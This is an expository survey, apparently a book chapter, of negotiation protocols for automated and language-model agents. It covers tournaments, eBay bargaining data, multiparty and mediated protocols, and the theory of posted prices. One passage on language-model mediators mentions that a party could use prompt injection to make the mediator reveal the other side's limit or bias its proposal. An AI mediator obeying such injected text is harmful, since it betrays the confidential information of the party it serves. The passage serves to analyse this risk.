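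The seller could offer a choice to learn how much Friday delivery is worth to the buyer, which those three bids do not show. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) uses a protocol in which an agent can send several offers in one turn and the counterpart can accept any of them. If the seller offers $85 with Friday delivery or $79 without, and the buyer takes the first, Friday delivery is worth at least $6 to the buyer. This helps the agents find the extra $8 of surplus, but the seller also learns how much it could charge for Friday delivery next time.

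Learning about another agent from its offers can be slow, especially when no deal is possible. In one example from Vente and colleagues, two drones bargain over who will patrol which sector. One has too little power to climb to a certain sector, but it has no way to communicate this and can only keep refusing. They added another typed field in which an agent can permanently rule out a value. In 1,044,900 simulated negotiations over five issues with five possible values each, agents with the extra field needed substantially fewer messages, and their deals were no worse.

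The test somewhat favored the new field, because the simulation placed the constraints on the values the counterpart wanted most, where a warning saves the most time. The agents also declared their constraints honestly. In a sale, the seller would have an incentive to declare "nothing under $85" even if it would accept less.

### Tournaments between negotiating agents

Since 2010, researchers have entered agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which sets a new challenge every year. The competition and its software platform have produced more than 100 agents and test scenarios. Renting and colleagues concluded from the competition that no single strategy is best in every setting. In their own ANAC-style tournament of past competitors, pairs of agents alternated offers for up to 60 seconds, and the winner's average payoff was only about 0.01% higher than the runner-up's.

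They then built an agent with adjustable settings, including the concession exponent and the rules for accepting late in the negotiation. An automatic search tuned it on matches against 20 other agents in 56 scenarios. Testing one combination of settings on all 1,120 matches would have taken over 18 hours, so the search dropped poor combinations early. The tuned agent won the tournament, with a payoff 5.1% higher than the next-best agent's.

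This suggests that how fast an agent should concede depends on the opponents and the scenarios, and that tuning can find the right speed when past opponents are available to practice on. A principal's agent may not have such opponents in an open market. Renting and colleagues also left out discounting and reservation values, so agents lost nothing by holding out unless they missed the deadline.

### Twenty-five million negotiations on eBay

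eBay's Best Offer feature shows how people bargain under nearly the same rules. The seller's list price serves as the first offer. A buyer can pay it or bid lower, and the seller can accept, decline or counter. In the period studied, each side could make up to three further offers, and each offer expired after 48 hours. A buyer could bid again after the seller declined. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analyzed 88 million listings from 2012 and 2013, of which about 25 million attracted an offer. The data cover 4.7 million buyers and 1.2 million sellers.

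Sellers accepted 33% of first bids, declined 40% and countered 27%. Rubinstein's result predicts that they would accept every first bid. A deal was reached in 45% of negotiations. Buyers' first bids averaged 61% of the list price, and agreed prices averaged 73%.

A negotiation should fail when the buyer's limit is below the seller's. Freyberger and Larsen used 12,012 negotiations over 36 standard products from the same data to estimate how often talks fail when a deal would have benefited both sides. For the median product, at least 37% of such negotiations failed, and this minimum ranged from 18% to 54% across products. The estimates depend on assumptions about behavior, such as that buyers who value an item more tend to bid more. Some of these sellers may also have sold to someone else later. Even so, the loss is large for a protocol with such simple rules. The minimum was a little lower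 when the two sides exchanged messages, though not significantly. A natural experiment on eBay's German site tests the effect of messages more directly.

Patient buyers paid less for used goods, as the theory predicts. Backus and colleagues treated buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest shipping. These buyers paid less by about 7% of the item's usual price, or 6% after allowing for experience. For new goods there was no significant difference. Choosing slow shipping may also be a sign of thrift, and thrifty buyers may bargain harder. In the regression for used goods, doubling a buyer's bargaining experience was also associated with a price about 1.3% lower. But patience and experience together explained well under 1% of the variation in prices.

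For cheap items, more buyers paid the list price, and sellers were more likely to accept the first bid. Backus and colleagues took this as evidence that each offer takes a fixed amount of effort, probably in time and attention. Software agents would remove most of that effort, so people who delegate to them may bargain over things that nobody haggles over today.

Rubinstein's model does not account for the habit of splitting the difference. About 7% of eBay offers fell exactly halfway between the last two prices, and these were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the size of the concession alone would suggest. Recipients were more likely to accept an exact split than an offer slightly better for them. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same preference in seven very different markets and disputes.

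The halfway point depends on the offers, though, not on how the surplus is divided. If the camera's seller asks for $95 and the buyer bids $65, splitting the difference gives a price of $80. If the seller asks for $115 instead, the price rises to $90, and the seller gets three quarters of the surplus from a compromise that looks fair.

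## Protocols for many parties and for mediators

With two agents, only one offer is open at a time, and one acceptance closes the deal. Suppose instead that the camera has two owners, each of whom has an agent and wants at least $30. The buyer's agent offers $40 to each owner. The first owner's agent accepts, but the second owner's agent asks for $50. The rules must specify whether the buyer's offer is still open, whether the first acceptance still counts, and who must answer the new demand.

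Either owner can also block the sale. If the first owner has settled for $35, the second can ask for as much as $65, and no one gains if the talks fail.

Theory offers little guidance here because, as Shaked showed, Rubinstein's single prediction disappears when three parties must all accept. If their discount factors are above one half, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium. This is because a proposer who asks for more than expected has to leave at least one of the others with half the surplus or less. If everyone expects an agent that refuses such an offer to get the whole surplus in the next round, that agent will refuse, because waiting is worth more to it than half the surplus now.

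### Taking turns or voting

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol for any number of agents. Only one offer is open at a time, and the agents act in a fixed order. On its turn, each can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or end the negotiation for everyone. An offer becomes a deal once all the other agents have accepted it one after another. In the camera sale, the second owner's demand cancels both the buyer's offer and the first owner's acceptance of it. If the buyer and then the first owner accept the new terms, the camera sells for $90.

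The same paper defines a voting variant, the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol. In each round, every agent makes an offer, and then they all vote on each offer in order. The first offer that everyone accepts becomes the deal. No agent can walk away, but an agent can get the same result by rejecting every offer until the deadline. Agents learn from the votes which offers the others would accept, but voting takes time. A round with three agents needs three offers and up to nine votes, compared with three messages under the stacked protocol.

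Aydoğan and colleagues ran 600 negotiations under each protocol, with three agents, ten scenarios and a three-minute deadline. Each agent scored its deal from 0 to 1, and the three scores averaged 2.35 in total under the stacked protocol and 2.17 under the voting protocol. The stacked protocol did better in all ten scenarios, both on this total and on the product of the scores, which rewards even deals.

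This is weak evidence against voting. The agents completed about 15,000 rounds under the stacked protocol but only 3,000 with voting, and the experiment did not compare equal numbers of rounds. The agents also based their offers on time and ignored the votes, so the main benefit of voting could not affect the results. For language models, though, the extra messages would matter. If each message takes two seconds, three minutes allows 30 rounds of the stacked protocol but only seven with voting.

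### MiCRO with three agents

A simple strategy called MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) had already done well in two-party tournaments. The agent ranks every possible deal from best to worst for its principal and opens with the best. It moves one place down the list only if it has made no more distinct offers than its counterpart, and otherwise repeats an old offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the lowest-ranked offer it is currently willing to make. It does not try to estimate the counterpart's preferences.

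Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, have an agent with several counterparts match the concessions of the slowest one. If it matched the fastest, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third conceded nothing and benefited. Matching the slowest could cause a deadlock, in which one agent kept accepting another's old offer, the third kept rejecting it, and nobody offered anything new. They fixed this by counting an acceptance as a concession.

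They tested MiCRO against the winners of three ANAC competitions that used three-party negotiations. The four strategies played in all 20 possible trios across ten scenarios, and the agents in each trio swapped preferences so that each played every role. Scores are out of 100, and failed negotiations count toward the average:

| Strategy | Average score | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
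| MiCRO | 81.4 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018 winner) | 80.5 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 79.6 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 75.8 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent may not be statistically significant, but MiCRO kept up with agents built to win even though it learns nothing about its opponents. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues took this partly as a sign that the competition's scenarios are too easy.

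When all three agents used MiCRO, they averaged 83.7 each, and none could have done better by switching to one of the other strategies. Scores were lowest when two MiCRO agents negotiated with one PonPoko agent, averaging 63.1 for MiCRO and 61.5 for PonPoko. A MiCRO agent stops conceding when any counterpart stops. This protects it from exploitation, but it probably also left many of these negotiations without a deal.

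No concession strategy can remove a veto that the protocol grants. Earlier multiparty protocols required everyone's consent, but *MOPaC* (2022), a protocol for partial agreement, lets some of the parties make a deal without the rest. If four buyers want to pool an order for a discount, three of them could go ahead without the fourth. *MOPaC* would not help with the camera, because that sale needs both owners.

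### One draft that everyone votes on

MiCRO needs a ranking of every possible deal, which is practical when there are a few thousand. A contract with 50 yes-or-no clauses has about 10^15 versions. If the value of one clause also depends on another, an agent can't score the contract with a weighted sum. Suppose the camera's seller also has a lens and an adapter, priced at $10 each. Together they are worth $40 to the buyer, but neither is useful alone. The buyer would lose $10 by adding only one of them but gain $20 by adding both.

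Human mediators often handle complicated disputes with a single text. The mediator writes one draft, the parties respond to it, and the mediator revises it and asks again. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, turned this into an algorithm for two agents and a contract with 100 yes-or-no clauses:

1. The mediator proposes a random contract.
2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
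3. If both accept, this draft becomes the new base. Otherwise, the base remains the last draft that both accepted.
4. The mediator changes one randomly chosen clause of the base and asks for another vote. This continues for a fixed number of proposals.

The value of a contract to an agent depends on pairs of clauses:

```
U = sum over all i and j of  H(i,j) · S(i) · S(j)
```

*S(i)* is 1 if the contract includes clause *i* and 0 if not. *H(i,j)* is the value that agent gets from having clauses *i* and *j* together, which the simulation drew at random between −1 and 1.

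A strict agent, which the paper calls a hill-climber, accepts a draft only if it is better than the base. A strict buyer would therefore reject the lens alone and the adapter alone, and never get both. A tolerant agent, or annealer, sometimes accepts a loss. It uses simulated annealing, a standard optimization method, which sets the probability of accepting a worse draft:

```
P(accept) = e^(−loss / T)
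```

*T*, the temperature, falls as the negotiation goes on. The agent accepts a loss of 2 about 82% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 14% of the time at a temperature of 1. By the end, the agent behaves like a strict one.

In the results, each agent's score is a percentage of the value of its own best possible contract, and the total is a percentage of the highest possible total:

| Pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
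|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 73% | 74% | 86% |
| Agent 1 strict, agent 2 tolerant | 99% | 51% | 86% |
| Both tolerant | 84% | 84% | 98% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A strict agent gets 99% instead of 84% against a tolerant agent, and about 74% instead of 51% against a strict one. Each agent therefore does better by being strict, whatever the other does, but two tolerant agents both do better than two strict ones. When a tolerant agent meets a strict one, it accepts almost anything early on, so the strict agent's votes alone steer the contract.

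Klein and colleagues tried two remedies that failed. Starting the tolerant agent at a low temperature protected it, but the total was only slightly better than with two strict agents. The second remedy was an agent that started tolerant and became strict if its counterpart was strict. It needed several hundred proposals to tell, which was too late because the first 100 proposals settled between 40% and 60% of the final value.

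Making the mediator tolerant, rather than the agents, worked. The agents can stay strict, but the mediator sometimes builds on a draft that one or both of them rejected, though less often as time passes. The agents also mark each vote as strong or weak, so that one agent's strong acceptance can override the other's weak rejection. When the agents voted truthfully, the total reached about 99% of the maximum.

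An agent can cheat this mediator by marking every vote as strong. Against a truthful counterpart, the exaggerator got 93% and the truthful agent 66%, which brought the dilemma back. Limiting the number of strong votes did not help, since an exaggerator could save them for the end. A running limit on overrides did help, by preventing either agent from ever getting more than three overrides ahead. An exaggerator then got 78% against a truthful agent, less than the 84% it would have got by being truthful, because it wasted its overrides on small gains while the truthful agent used its own on clauses that mattered.

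Truthful voting also did better than exaggerating at random or only near the end. But these results come from simulations of a few ways of lying. Klein and colleagues did not prove that the protocol is strategy-proof, which would mean that telling the truth is a best move whatever the others do.

A mediator that can ignore votes could use that power to favor one side. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) describes a version without a mediator, designed to avoid this problem. The agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and a dice roll that both can see determines whether a rejected change goes through anyway. Each agent starts with two tokens and must give one to the other side whenever it overrides a rejection. This version also reached 99% of the maximum, and it needed about 200 proposals, compared with 2,500 in the mediated runs,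 because the agents proposed changes they wanted instead of random ones.

### Bidding to a mediator

Agents can tell the mediator in advance which contracts they like, instead of voting on one draft at a time. *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) describes a protocol in which each agent samples contracts at random and adjusts each sample to find a better one nearby. The agent then bids on groups of similar contracts, stating what they are worth to it. The mediator looks for sets of bids, one from each agent, that a single contract can satisfy, and chooses the set with the highest total value.

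For example, the camera's buyer might bid $30 on any contract that includes both the lens and the adapter, while the seller bids $25 on any contract in which the buyer collects the camera. One contract can satisfy both bids, so the mediator picks it unless another combination is worth more than $55. In simulations with large numbers of interdependent contracts, this method did substantially better than earlier ones.

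Finding a combination of bids that overlap takes the mediator much more computation as the number of agents grows. If each agent submits 100 bids, two agents produce 10,000 combinations and five produce 10 billion. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007) had the mediator narrow the possibilities in several phases, which made negotiations with up to ten agents feasible. The bids may also fail to overlap. *Balancing Utility and Deal Probability for Auction-Based Negotiations*, by Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues, reports that performance dropped sharply when the agents' preferences were highly irregular, and that results improved when agents weighed the value of a bid against its chance of leading to a deal.

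### What a mediator changes for manipulation

In the single-text protocol, an agent reads drafts from the mediator and sends back votes, so the camera's seller cannot tell the buyer's agent about a rival at noon or send it an injected instruction. The seller can still misreport to the mediator by exaggerating its votes or overstating the value of its bids. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, point out that when some agents are self-interested, nobody can tell whether the preferences an agent discloses are its real ones.

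The parties also have to trust the mediator with whatever they tell it, and trust its operator to follow its own rules. Voting on drafts reveals preferences gradually, while a mediator that collects full valuations at the start may learn far more than it needs. If a buyer discloses its $100 limit to a dishonest mediator, it is no safer than if it had told the seller directly.

### Language models as mediators

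An honest mediator could help because agents may misuse what they learn about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studied two copies of the same model trading resources, each knowing how the other ranked them. When the agents also learned each other's exact values, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, and its agents made more counter-offers that raised their own gain at the expense of the total. Claude Sonnet 5's total rose from 72% to 86%, so the effect depends on the model. The study also tested a mediator that proposed trades for both agents to accept or reject. The mediator worked best with full information, while direct talk was better when information was scarce.

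People may be more willing to share such information once they have a deal to fall back on. In an experiment reported in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain, using chat and binding offers. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

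Both sides accepted in 87% of these pairs. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. In the camera sale, after agreeing on $80, the buyer could reveal that it needs the camera by Friday. The seller could still ask for most of the $10 that getting the camera by Friday is worth to the buyer, but could not take away the $80 deal.

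The comparison pairs had no chance to reopen their deals, so some of the benefit may have come from that chance rather than from the model. But earlier software that let pairs reopen their deals did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software calculated its proposals from preferences people had entered before negotiating, and the pairs had to renegotiate to adopt them.

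Other tests of language-model mediators had mixed results. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), models suggested more trade-offs than human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. They also appeared better at finding joint gains, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated conflicts from eight domains. The best model closed only about a third of the gap in consensus that remained without a mediator.

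These mediators work in ordinary language, which restores some of the risk that structured protocols remove. A party can lie in a confidential interview or try a prompt injection. If the model has also learned the other side's limit, a successful injection could reveal that limit or bias the proposal. A mediator that accepts only votes and bids in a fixed format avoids this injection risk, but it can't ask parties to explain their preferences, such as why Friday matters to the buyer.

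## Posted prices and take-it-or-leave-it offers

Agents may exaggerate to a mediator because their reports can change the deal. A posted price removes that incentive. Someone fixes a price in advance, and each agent can accept or reject it but can't make a counter-offer. If both accept, the camera is sold at that price.

### Why a fixed price is strategy-proof

A posted price is strategy-proof because an honest answer is always an agent's best move. Suppose the price is $80. A buyer agent with a limit of $100 gains $20 if the sale goes through, so it should say yes. With a limit of $70 it would lose $10, so it should say no. If the seller refuses, the buyer's answer makes no difference. Each agent can therefore follow one rule, regardless of what the other does:

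```
buyer:   yes if price ≤ limit, otherwise no
seller:  yes if price ≥ limit, otherwise no
```

The buyer agent doesn't have to estimate the seller's limit or read anything the seller writes about the price. If the price is 80 and the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is still below that value whether or not another buyer is coming at noon. A stronger model has no advantage here, unlike in Anthropic's office market. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, give similar reasons for wanting such protocols. Agents don't need to form beliefs about each other, they have fewer chances to make mistakes, and nobody can exploit the less sophisticated ones.

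All this holds only if the price does not depend on what the two agents report. Suppose a platform instead set the price halfway between their reported limits. If the seller honestly reported a limit of $60, the camera's buyer would pay $80 if it reported its true limit of $100, but only $65 if it reported $70.

When one of the parties names the price in a take-it-or-leave-it offer, only the other has such an easy decision.

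### Why no protocol catches every good trade

A posted price of $50 would lose the camera sale, because the seller would refuse. A protocol that adjusted the price to the two parties might save this sale, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no protocol can save them all. Their theorem covers one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item, under these conditions:

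- Each side knows its own reservation price but not the other's, and the two prices are statistically independent.
- Each reservation price can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these conditions, no protocol can simultaneously produce a trade exactly when the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, give each side a reason to take part whatever its limit, and operate without outside money.

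The theorem applies to free-text bargaining as well as to typed offers. If each agent is using its best strategy against the other's, under any form of bargaining, a trusted intermediary could ask both agents for their limits and carry out those strategies for them. Neither agent would gain by lying to the intermediary, because lying would only replace its best strategy with another one. This argument is called the revelation principle, and because of it Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to rule out protocols in which both sides report honestly.

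The obstacle is the cost of making honesty worthwhile. The buyer will report its limit truthfully if it pays the lowest limit it could have reported and still bought the camera, which is the seller's $60. The seller will be truthful if it receives the highest limit it could have reported and still sold, which is the buyer's $100. Each side then gains $40, but the trade creates only $40 in total, so someone has to supply another $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that other payment rules can't avoid a shortfall on average. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, describes the problem in terms of information rents, which are what the parties gain because others do not know their limits. In a fully efficient protocol, these rents add up to more than the total gains from trade.

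A sponsor could cover the shortfall, but Hagen and Hernando-Veciana note that the two agents could then collude to cheat the sponsor. If the buyer reported a limit of $1,000 and the seller a limit of zero, the buyer would pay nothing and the seller would receive $1,000.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends on its conditions. In one of their examples, the seller's limit is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3. A posted price of $2 then allows every trade that would benefit both sides. But if there is even a small chance of any limit in between, full efficiency becomes impossible again. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade can also be possible when how much someone values an item depends on how much money they have.

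### Why strategy-proof trade means a posted price

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only strategy-proof protocols, meaning those in which both traders have a best move whatever the other does. The result assumes that taking part never leaves either side worse off and that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. It does not rule out protocols that do better than a posted price, but those protocols are not strategy-proof.

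The price the buyer pays can't depend on the buyer's own report, because the buyer would then report whatever produced the lowest price. For the same reason, the amount the seller receives can't depend on the seller's report. The buyer pays what the seller receives, so the price can't depend on either report. A computer could still draw the price at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on either agent.

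Hagen and Hernando-Veciana extended the result to several goods. Someone outside the negotiation fixes a bundle, such as one camera and two batteries, and its price. Each agent says how many bundles it wants to trade, and they trade the smaller number. The agents can't change the bundle's contents, even if the buyer needs only one battery.

Part of the restriction comes from requiring the seller to receive exactly what the buyer pays. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a strategy-proof protocol that produces larger average gains from trade than any posted price, but some of the buyer's money may go to a third party.

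### A worked example

Suppose that each side's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100. Call the buyer's limit *b* and the seller's *s*. The buyer's limit is higher half the time, and smaller gaps are more common than larger ones. A gap of size *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the average attainable surplus is:

```
∫ from 0 to 1 of  d·(1 − d) dd  =  1/6
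```

With a posted price of 1/2, both agents accept in a quarter of cases. The average limit is 3/4 for buyers who accept and 1/4 for sellers who accept, so the average surplus per sale is 1/2. The average surplus over all cases is 1/8, which the two sides share equally.

If the seller makes a single offer *p*, it sells with probability 1 − *p* and gains *p* − *s* from a sale, so its expected gain is highest at *p* = (1 + *s*)/2. The expected total gain is again 1/8, but the seller gets two thirds of it. If the buyer makes the only offer instead, its best bid is half its limit, and it gets two thirds of the total.

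In the sealed-bid double auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyzed, both sides submit a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Each side has a reason to shade its price. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the shading follows straight lines:

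```
seller asks   (2/3)·s + 1/4
buyer bids    (2/3)·b + 1/12
```

The agents then trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The expected surplus, summed over gaps from 1/4 to 1, is 9/64.

| Protocol | Chance of trade | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at 1/2 | 25% | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller names the price | 25% | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 75% |
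| Buyer names the price | 25% | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Double auction (linear) | 28% | 9/128 | 9/128 | 9/64 | 84% |

Suppose the camera's seller will accept no less than $60, the buyer will pay no more than $100, and each knows only that the other's limit is between $0 and $100. The seller refuses a posted price of $50. If the buyer names the price, it also offers $50, and the seller refuses. If the seller names the price, it asks for $80 and the buyer accepts. In the double auction, the seller asks for $65, the buyer bids $75, and they trade at $70.

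No voluntary protocol without a subsidy can do better than 84% in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the average gap between the two limits must be at least 1/2 among pairs that trade, however they bargain. The average gap is only 1/3 among all pairs that ought to trade, so any protocol has to lose some trades with small gaps. The double auction loses only those trades, whereas a posted price of 1/2 loses the camera sale, where the gap is 0.4, but allows a sale between a buyer at 0.51 and a seller at 0.49, where the gap is 0.02.

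The 84% is not guaranteed, however. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) found infinitely many other equilibria in the double auction, with efficiencies from the best possible down to zero. For example, if every seller asks for 1 and every buyer bids 0, nobody trades and nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. But in eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids were broadly consistent with the linear equilibrium.

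A double auction also gives agents a reason to listen to each other again, because the buyer's best bid depends on what it expects the seller to ask. A buyer agent that believes the owner paid $82, for example, may bid more. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studied traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. If nobody can observe how many steps a trader thinks ahead, only posted prices, possibly chosen at random, keep honest reporting optimal. This result seems to fit language models well, since a principal rarely knows how deeply the counterpart's model reasons. In the uniform example, removing the need to guess lowers efficiency by about nine percentage points.

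### How much a well-chosen price guarantees

With other distributions, a posted price can do much worse. Blumrosen and Dobzinski proved that for any constant share of the surplus, however small, there are distributions for which even the best fixed price achieves less. Dobzinski and Shaulker recount this result in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026).

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, proved that the best posted price always achieves at least 73.8% of the highest possible welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Jiang, Gao and Cai found the same guarantee independently. Earlier work had narrowed the answer to between 72.9% and 73.8%. Welfare, unlike surplus, includes what the item is worth to a seller that keeps it, so it can be high even when a negotiation fails. If the seller keeps the camera, welfare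 is $60 out of a possible $100, or 60%, although the parties have realized none of the surplus.

Lin and colleagues also worked out what the best price guarantees as a share of the surplus. The answer depends on how large the average attainable surplus is compared with the seller's average reservation price:

| Attainable surplus, relative to the seller's reservation price | Guaranteed share of the surplus |
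|---|---|
| Equal | 54% |
| One tenth | 36% |
| One hundredth | 26% |

These guarantees are for the worst case. In the uniform example, the ratio is one third, so the guarantee lies between 36% and 54%, but a price of 1/2 achieves 75%. In the worst cases, nearly all buyers would pay an ordinary amount, but a very few would pay an enormous sum. For example, most people might want an old camera only for taking pictures, while one buyer in ten thousand is a collector. A low price suits the ordinary buyers but excludes sellers with higher limits, while at a price high enough for every seller, only the collector buys.

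Choosing the best price requires knowing the distribution of both sides' reservation prices. Lin and colleagues note that the 73.8% guarantee also holds if the designer knows only one side's distribution, provided the price can be randomized. Liu, Ren and Wang (2023) found in *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* that if the designer knows only one earlier seller's reservation price, posting that price gives at least as good a welfare guarantee as any randomized price.

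McAfee's bound is easier to use in practice. For any posted price *p*:

```
share of surplus realized  ≥  the smaller of
    the share of sellers who would accept p
    the share of buyers who would accept p
```

If 60% of sellers and 70% of buyers would accept $80, that price realizes at least 60% of the attainable surplus on average. So when the median buyer values the item more than the median seller does, any price between those two values realizes at least half. A marketplace could estimate these acceptance rates from past answers. McAfee also found that, in a family of examples, posted prices lose the largest share of the surplus when sellers' costs are high relative to buyers' values and the total surplus is therefore small.

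Protocols that are not strategy-proof have stronger guarantees. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best protocol for any given pair of distributions secures at least half the surplus, and in some cases hardly more. They also report that a much simpler protocol, in which a coin flip decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, secures at least 1/e of the surplus, or about 37%. But these guarantees assume that agents know the relevant distributions and respond to them correctly. For example, the agent that wins the coin flip has to calculate its best offer.

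### The case for refusing to haggle

*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) proves that a seller who meets risk-neutral buyers one at a time does best by quoting each a single price and sending away anyone who refuses. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse a high price and wait for a lower one, and the seller's loss from this always outweighs the gain.

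In the earlier example of a buyer whose limit is $100 with a 40% chance and $70 otherwise, a seller that couldn't commit to a price gained $10.60 on average. If the seller can commit to $100, a buyer with the higher limit accepts because no lower offer will follow. The seller then has a 40% chance of gaining $40, for an average gain of $16.

The buyer's average gain falls from $10.80 to zero. The total surplus also falls, from $21.40 to $16, because a buyer with a limit of $70 no longer gets the camera. A firm price can therefore be best for the seller while reducing the total surplus. A principal should not treat a seller's preference for a firm price as evidence that it is efficient.

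The result depends on the seller's commitment to its price. Once the buyer has refused $100, the seller knows that the buyer's limit is $70 and would gain $10 by lowering the price. If the buyer expects this, it will refuse $100 even when its limit is $100. Riley and Zeckhauser assumed that sellers can commit and that buyers know it. In a footnote, they added that the ideal strategy for sellers who can get away with it is to claim that the price is fixed but lower it when they might otherwise lose a sale, as antique shops may do.

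A structured protocol can supply some of this commitment by closing the negotiation after one refusal. The seller may still be able to relist the camera an hour later at a lower price, or under another account. A buyer agent that has seen a seller do this should be suspicious of that seller's "final" offers.

Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001) found in *When to Haggle* that even a seller who can commit to a firm price can sometimes do better by haggling with a risk-averse buyer. The seller makes an offer and, if the buyer refuses, makes a second one only some of the time. The buyer may then pay more to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing.

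Haggling can also be profitable when the other party isn't strategic enough to wait. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading language models. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then made measured concessions, and it had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. This suggests that a principal with the stronger negotiating agent would give something up by agreeing to a posted price. The result does not contradict Riley and Zeckhauser, because these models had no way to commit to a firm price.

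### What happens when a marketplace limits haggling

When a marketplace bans haggling, sellers can respond by changing their list prices. Zhang, Manchanda and Chu (2021), in *Meet Me Halfway*, modeled buyers' and sellers' responses on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, using transaction records and data they collected themselves. They then used the model to simulate a platform-wide ban on price negotiation.

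Zhang and colleagues' model includes the effort of starting to bargain and the loss of face it can involve, as well as sellers' ability to charge different buyers different prices. A ban on haggling spares people effort and embarrassment, but it would spare agents less, because they feel no embarrassment and send each message with little effort. Kuno (2026) points out in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* that Zhang and colleagues did not have the individual offers, so their model can simulate a complete ban but is of little use for studying other changes to the bargaining rules.

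Kuno studied offers on the Japanese marketplace Mercari, where buyers in 2020 and 2021 negotiated in public comments and did not have to buy at the agreed price. Buyers who promised to pay immediately were more likely to have their offers accepted and backed out less often. Using sales of a used iPhone model, Kuno also simulated a milder restriction, which stopped buyers from looking at other listings while they negotiated.

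Total welfare rose by about 138 yen per listing, but buyers did worse. Sellers worried less about buyers walking away, so they raised their list prices, and buyers also lost the chance to find a better deal in the meantime. The simulation assumes that buyers and sellers know each other's reservation prices, so it leaves out the main reason that posted prices lose trades. It does show how a rule that makes bargaining more reliable can benefit one side at the other's expense.

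### What a counterpart can still manipulate

A posted price is strategy-proof for a single sale, but not for a series in which earlier answers affect later prices. If a marketplace lowers tomorrow's price whenever buyers refuse today's, a buyer agent with a limit of $100 may refuse $80, hoping to pay $75 tomorrow. One remedy is to set each principal's price using only other principals' answers, though a principal with several accounts could get around this.

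The operator can also choose a rule that maximizes its own profit, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model of a broker who controls all trade between the two sides. In the uniform example, the broker allows a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, twice the gap that the linear double auction requires. Trade then yields only half the attainable surplus, and the broker keeps half of that.

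Personalized prices are a risk for buyers. If the seller learns the buyer's exact limit before posting a price, it can charge that amount every time. In the uniform example, this would make trade fully efficient but reduce the buyer's average gain from 1/24 to zero. The buyer agent would still be right to accept, because a price equal to its limit leaves it no worse off. Its principal loses the gain earlier, when the seller learns the limit, perhaps because the agent mentioned a budget in a previous chat or because the seller bought data on past purchases. A seller that shows everyone the same price cannot tailor it to each buyer's limit.

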